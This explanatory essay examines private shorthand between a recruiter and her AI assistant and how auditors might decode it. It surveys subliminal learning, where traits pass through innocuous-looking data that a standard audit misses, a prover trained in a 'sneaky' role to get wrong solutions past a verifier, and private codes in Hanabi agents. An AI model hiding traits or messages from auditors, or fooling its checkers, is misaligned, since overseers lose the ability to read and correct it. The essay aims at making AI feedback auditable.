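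### Signals that only some learners pick up

Some data can teach a model something that a human reader can't see in it. Alex Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They train a student model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat", and it may start its answers with "Purrfect!"

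Cloud and colleagues found little or no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained models that developers adapt for particular uses. The numbers therefore seemed to be an almost perfect private code, usable only by models closely related to the teacher. Later work has weakened that conclusion. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of comparisons with small models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did.

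| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median increase in those students' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model therefore makes a large difference in this setting but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base model when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from numbers the teacher had written.

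They also found that teaching and learning are partly separate abilities. Some versions of a model passed on preferences well but picked them up poorly, and reversing the roles of two models could greatly change the result. So if an auditor tries to decode one pair's log with another learner and fails, the code may be private, or the new learner may be poor at picking up preferences. Testing the same learner on a log whose meaning is known would help tell these apart.

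Some of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number, regardless of order. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched only these frequencies, and the lists kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. An auditor who shuffled a log to destroy any hidden message might therefore leave much of it intact.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that a standard audit of the training data wouldn't catch such a signal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe a more specialised method that can. They search for the instruction that would make the teacher's base model most likely to produce the data. They first adjust a set of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then ask the model to put it into words, and keep the sentences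 that explain the data best. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes did so even when a student trained on the data had learned nothing, so a log can contain a signal that a fresh learner doesn't pick up.

The proof that the true instruction fits best assumes that the auditor has the model that generated the data, a limit that *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) also points out. In practice, the method worked on real preference data that researchers had filtered to encourage traits such as flattery, including when the auditing model differed from the one that did the filtering.

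Changes in a student's weights can reveal its hidden trait without any of the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared these changes with the directions that represent different words inside the original model. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. With only 30 possible answers, the method ranked the right trait first for 25 students, while asking the students about their preferences did so for at most 17. A firm that stored a copy of its assistant before and after each update would give an auditor evidence that transcripts don't contain.

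The students often picked up only part of what the teacher had expressed. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students whose teacher loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the topic but mostly not the teacher's attitude towards it, so someone who inferred the teacher's opinion from theirs would have wrongly concluded that the teacher loved cats.

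In all these experiments, the teacher and the student were both models that hadn't adapted to each other. The recruiter shares no base model with her assistant, so there is little reason to expect her typed corrections to carry this kind of signal. But her log also contains the assistant's replies. If the firm trains its next assistant on the whole log, a trait could pass from the old assistant to the new one through text that the recruiter and the auditor both consider harmless.

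## Ways to keep feedback readable to others, and what they cost

An auditor who arrives afterward can use only what the firm happened to keep. The firm could act earlier, while the recruiter and her assistant are still developing their shorthand, so that others can follow it later.

### Adding true comments

The Goldman–Mathias test is a definition, but an auditor could also run it as an experiment. This use is inferred from the theory. The auditor would take a stored copy of the assistant, replay one of the recruiter's corrections with some accurate comments added, and check whether the assistant still reaches the same conclusion.

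The test depends on whether pairs of concepts clash, so the best comments to add are the teacher's own messages from elsewhere in the log that are also true of the current case. A log with 100 different messages has only 4,950 pairs to try.

The auditor also needs a baseline, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If the assistant changes its answer in 5% of replays with nothing added, there is a 64% chance of at least one change in 20 replays. A bigger difficulty is that the auditor has to know which comments are true. That requires some cases in which the recruiter's rule is already known, but with "too thin" the auditor is still trying to find out the rule.

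Even a clear change of mind doesn't prove there is a private code. The learner who switched from odd numbers to primes had a good reason that anyone could follow. The check also misses the two recruiters who mark the start or the end of a vacancy, since both pass.

The check becomes stricter if the learner must also keep its first guess, the one it has before seeing any examples, until a label contradicts it. Fallat and colleagues note that the Goldman–Mathias definition doesn't require the learner to have such a guess. A real assistant usually does, because it displays the applications in some order before the recruiter types anything. If its first guess on the ring is {0,1}, "item 1, yes" can no longer teach it {1,2}, and "item 0, yes" can no longer teach it {3,0}, because both labels fit {0,1}, so both recruiters now fail. Fallat and colleagues' argument for the subsets of two items, a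 class equivalent to the ring, shows that under this rule some concept always needs two examples.

The stricter check also rejects some lessons that outsiders can read. In the warehouse that closes overnight, an auditor with the full list of messages can decode a recruiter who marks the start, but an assistant whose first guess is {0,1} would never learn {1,2} from her message "item 1, yes". An auditor who also has the full list of concepts would do better to try matching the two lists directly, as in Fallat and colleagues' strong test. Teachers may need more examples to pass that test.

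### Changing partners

A code that only two partners know stops working when one of them is replaced. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. The researchers trained agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and then paired agents that had trained separately.

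| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Nobody would have noticed the problem from the agents' scores with the partners they trained with.

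Other-Play prevents some of these codes by changing what the agents practise. Ordinary self-play looks for strategies π¹ and π² with the highest average score, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, and E is the average over these relabellings. In Hanabi, the relabellings shuffle the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code that depends on red having a special meaning then fails in training. The definition of collusion that Zilles and colleagues based on relabelling, described earlier, rests on much the same idea.

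Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 point with a familiar partner but about 0.11 on average with a stranger. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever and earns 0.9 with either.

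Reversing the order of the shifts on the ring turns a recruiter who marks the start into one who marks the end. If a pair practised with random relabellings, as in Other-Play, any lesson with one true label would succeed only half the time. Two labels for neighbouring shifts would always succeed, so Other-Play would push the pair towards the classical lesson, which is twice as long. This is an inference from the method, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested on games.

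They also tried two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. People averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. This is a small study of one game, but the difference is large.

Other-Play doesn't remove every private code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. The designer also has to know which relabellings leave the problem unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn such symmetries, including some that aren't simple relabellings, but nobody has a list of them for a recruiter's phrases.

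Researchers usually treat agents from separate training runs of the same program as strangers, which might make the test too easy. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varied the details of the program, as independent engineers might. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Other-Play agents scored an average of 4.85 with agents from a different version and 4.89 with agents from the same version. The researchers tested only one game and kept only the 11 of 22 versions that played well with themselves.

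But working well with other machines doesn't guarantee working well with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi agents from a newer method that keeps their choices more random during training. The agents scored 24.43 with separately trained agents of the same kind, almost exactly what they scored with their own partners, but 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions written by human players. (A game that ends in three mistakes counts as zero.) The agents had all arrived at the same code, but not one that people use. The recruiter's firm could be misled in the same way if it tested her shorthand on a second copy of the same assistant.

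Giving the human a new partner may therefore help an auditor more. The tangram experiments showed that people go back to longer descriptions for a newcomer. These take more work, but they also put explanations in the log. A firm that keeps logs for six months could give the recruiter a new assistant, with no memory of her habits, at least every six months. Each retained log would then probably include a period in which she had to explain herself.

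### Training with an outside reader

Developers can also reward a model for being understood by someone other than its partner. Milli and colleagues' method of training the student before the teacher works indirectly, by giving the teacher a student that expects ordinary examples. Later researchers included a reader in the training itself. They studied models' solutions to problems, not human feedback, so applying their results to the recruiter's log is again an inference.

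In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate.

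The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the prover was more accurate than before. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax.

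Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no separate roles, did not significantly improve the contractors' judgements, although the researchers warn that this part of the human testing had design flaws.

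In Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a second translates the solution, without changing the answer, into a form the verifier can check. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues used another model as the reader. They cut off the first model's reasoning partway through, gave the first part to the second model, and rewarded the first model if the second could reach the right answer from there.

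| Method | Accuracy when trained only for correct answers | Accuracy with a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues' game, as Kim and Lee report it | 80% | 60% |
| Kim and Lee's version of that game, with small models | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| Kim and Lee's separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen model | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama model | 50.0% | 45.0% |

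The translator seems to remove almost all of the tax, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to check. Lee and colleagues showed that a smaller model could make better use of the Qwen model's unfinished reasoning, though their method needed about 7% more computation per training step. They too used only models as readers. When they trained the Qwen model with a reader from the Llama family, its accuracy was 74.0%, lower than with no reader. Either the Llama reader was worse at maths, or learning to be understood by a less similar reader reduces accuracy more.

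A highly accurate model can still be easy to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 open models' reasoning to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy and 11th in usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading proprietary models because their developers released only summaries of the reasoning, which would also hinder an auditor.

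A translator would suit the recruiter, who could keep typing "too thin" while a second model wrote a full sentence in the log. The firm could test that sentence by asking a smaller model to use it to reproduce the new order of the applications. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it leads to the same answer, which different reasons can do. The translator could write "short CV" when the assistant had penalised a gap between jobs, so the firm would again need to include applicants who had only a short CV or only a gap.

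### Writing the convention down

The simplest way to make a convention public is to describe it. Hanabi players on hanab.live have done this with the H-group conventions, written rules about what hints mean. Chirra and colleagues gave the first level of these rules, with worked examples, to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. The researchers then paired the programs with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: a bot that follows the written rules, and bots trained on people's games.

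| Model | Rule-following bot, without the rules | Rule-following bot, with the rules | Bots trained on people, without the rules | Bots trained on people, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

The rule-following bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so the written rules gave Claude Fable 5.1 most of what it needed to understand the bot. The rules made little difference with the bots trained on people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built those bots from more than 147,000 games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), they explain that the H-group conventions aren't a single strategy, because the players all followed them but often mixed and adapted them within a game. A glossary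 of the recruiter's phrases would have the same weakness if her usage kept changing after she wrote it.

Worked examples may be as important as the definitions. Chirra and colleagues tested what the four models already knew about the conventions. The models earned 83–89% of the available points for recalling the rules, but were right on only 42–75% of the questions about applying them to a game. A glossary entry for "too thin" should therefore include a few real examples of its use, and at least one case that looks thin but isn't.

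A pair can follow written rules with very little loss in score. Chirra and colleagues trained another set of agents through self-play, but also rewarded them for making the same moves as GPT-6 Astra's program. These agents scored 24.28 with their own partners, compared with 24.48 for agents trained the same way without the reward. They scored much higher than those agents with the rule-following bot (21.97 versus 4.41) and with the bots trained on people (21.75 versus 11.64). Self-play could evidently have produced any of several almost equally good codes, and the written rules steered it to one that other players knew.

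A firm can also keep a running record of the learner's state. Chirra and colleagues required their coding agents to keep a ledger of the idea behind each program change, the test results, and the reason for keeping or rejecting the change. For the recruiter, a similar record would include the order of the applications before and after each correction, what was on her screen, how the assistant interpreted her, and the versions of the assistant and its notes in use. Such a record takes up storage and holds more of the applicants' personal data. Its reasons are also only those the model gave, so an auditor should still check them against what the model did.

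The assistant could ask the recruiter to confirm its interpretation, and wouldn't need to ask often. Suppose again that she has a 1% chance of switching between marking the start and marking the end from one vacancy to the next. If she marked both shifts for one vacancy in every 22, an auditor who interpreted each of the others using the nearest confirmed vacancy would, on average, be right at least 90% of the time. She would need 23 labels for 22 vacancies, compared with 44 if she made every lesson readable by itself. Real phrases have more possible meanings and no known rate of change, so the firm would have to find a suitable interval by trial and error.

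### How often the problem arises

Developers who train a model for the general public usually give many raters written instructions and pool their judgements. This makes a private code between the model and any one rater unlikely. If 70% of raters marked the start of a vacancy and 30% marked the end, a model trained on all their messages would learn to read them as starts and misread the minority. No rater would have a private code with the model, but outsiders might still not know that most raters mark the start.

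Written instructions don't remove every difference in interpretation, since the researchers who labelled stored chats still disagreed. But much of the feedback in those chats was in ordinary language, and to understand most of it, an auditor would need the context more than a key to private terms.

In assistants that remember one user, such as those with the *TellOnce* add-on, nobody else's habits dilute that user's. An auditor can read what the assistant has learned if it is stored as a list of rules in plain words, even if some are wrong or out of date, but not if it is stored as an adjustment to a model's weights.

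More capable models could make the problem worse or better, depending on what developers ask of them. When Chirra and colleagues told coding agents to score as highly as possible with their own copies, the more capable models scored higher, but their scores also fell further when they were paired with strangers. When the goal was to play well with strangers, the more capable models were better at that too. An assistant trained only to please its current user is closer to the first case.

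Most of the evidence for private codes still comes from games, simulations and small networks. It shows that these codes can form and how they mislead outsiders, but not how many real assistants have one.

There are also good reasons to leave useful shorthand alone. It saved the students in the tangram experiments a lot of words, and strangers could still understand most descriptions of that kind. Some tasks depend on new conventions. In two layouts of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, partners have to work one out while they play. Other-Play agents, which can't do this, averaged −3 and −11 points with strangers, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218. A rule against new conventions would have prevented those higher scores. People may also reasonably want to keep some of what they tell an assistant private.

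The recruiter's shorthand is harder to accept because it affects applicants, who never see it and can't ask what it means. Her firm could let her keep using "too thin" but have her explain the phrase in a full sentence every few weeks and whenever the assistant changes. It could keep those explanations for as long as an applicant could challenge the decision.
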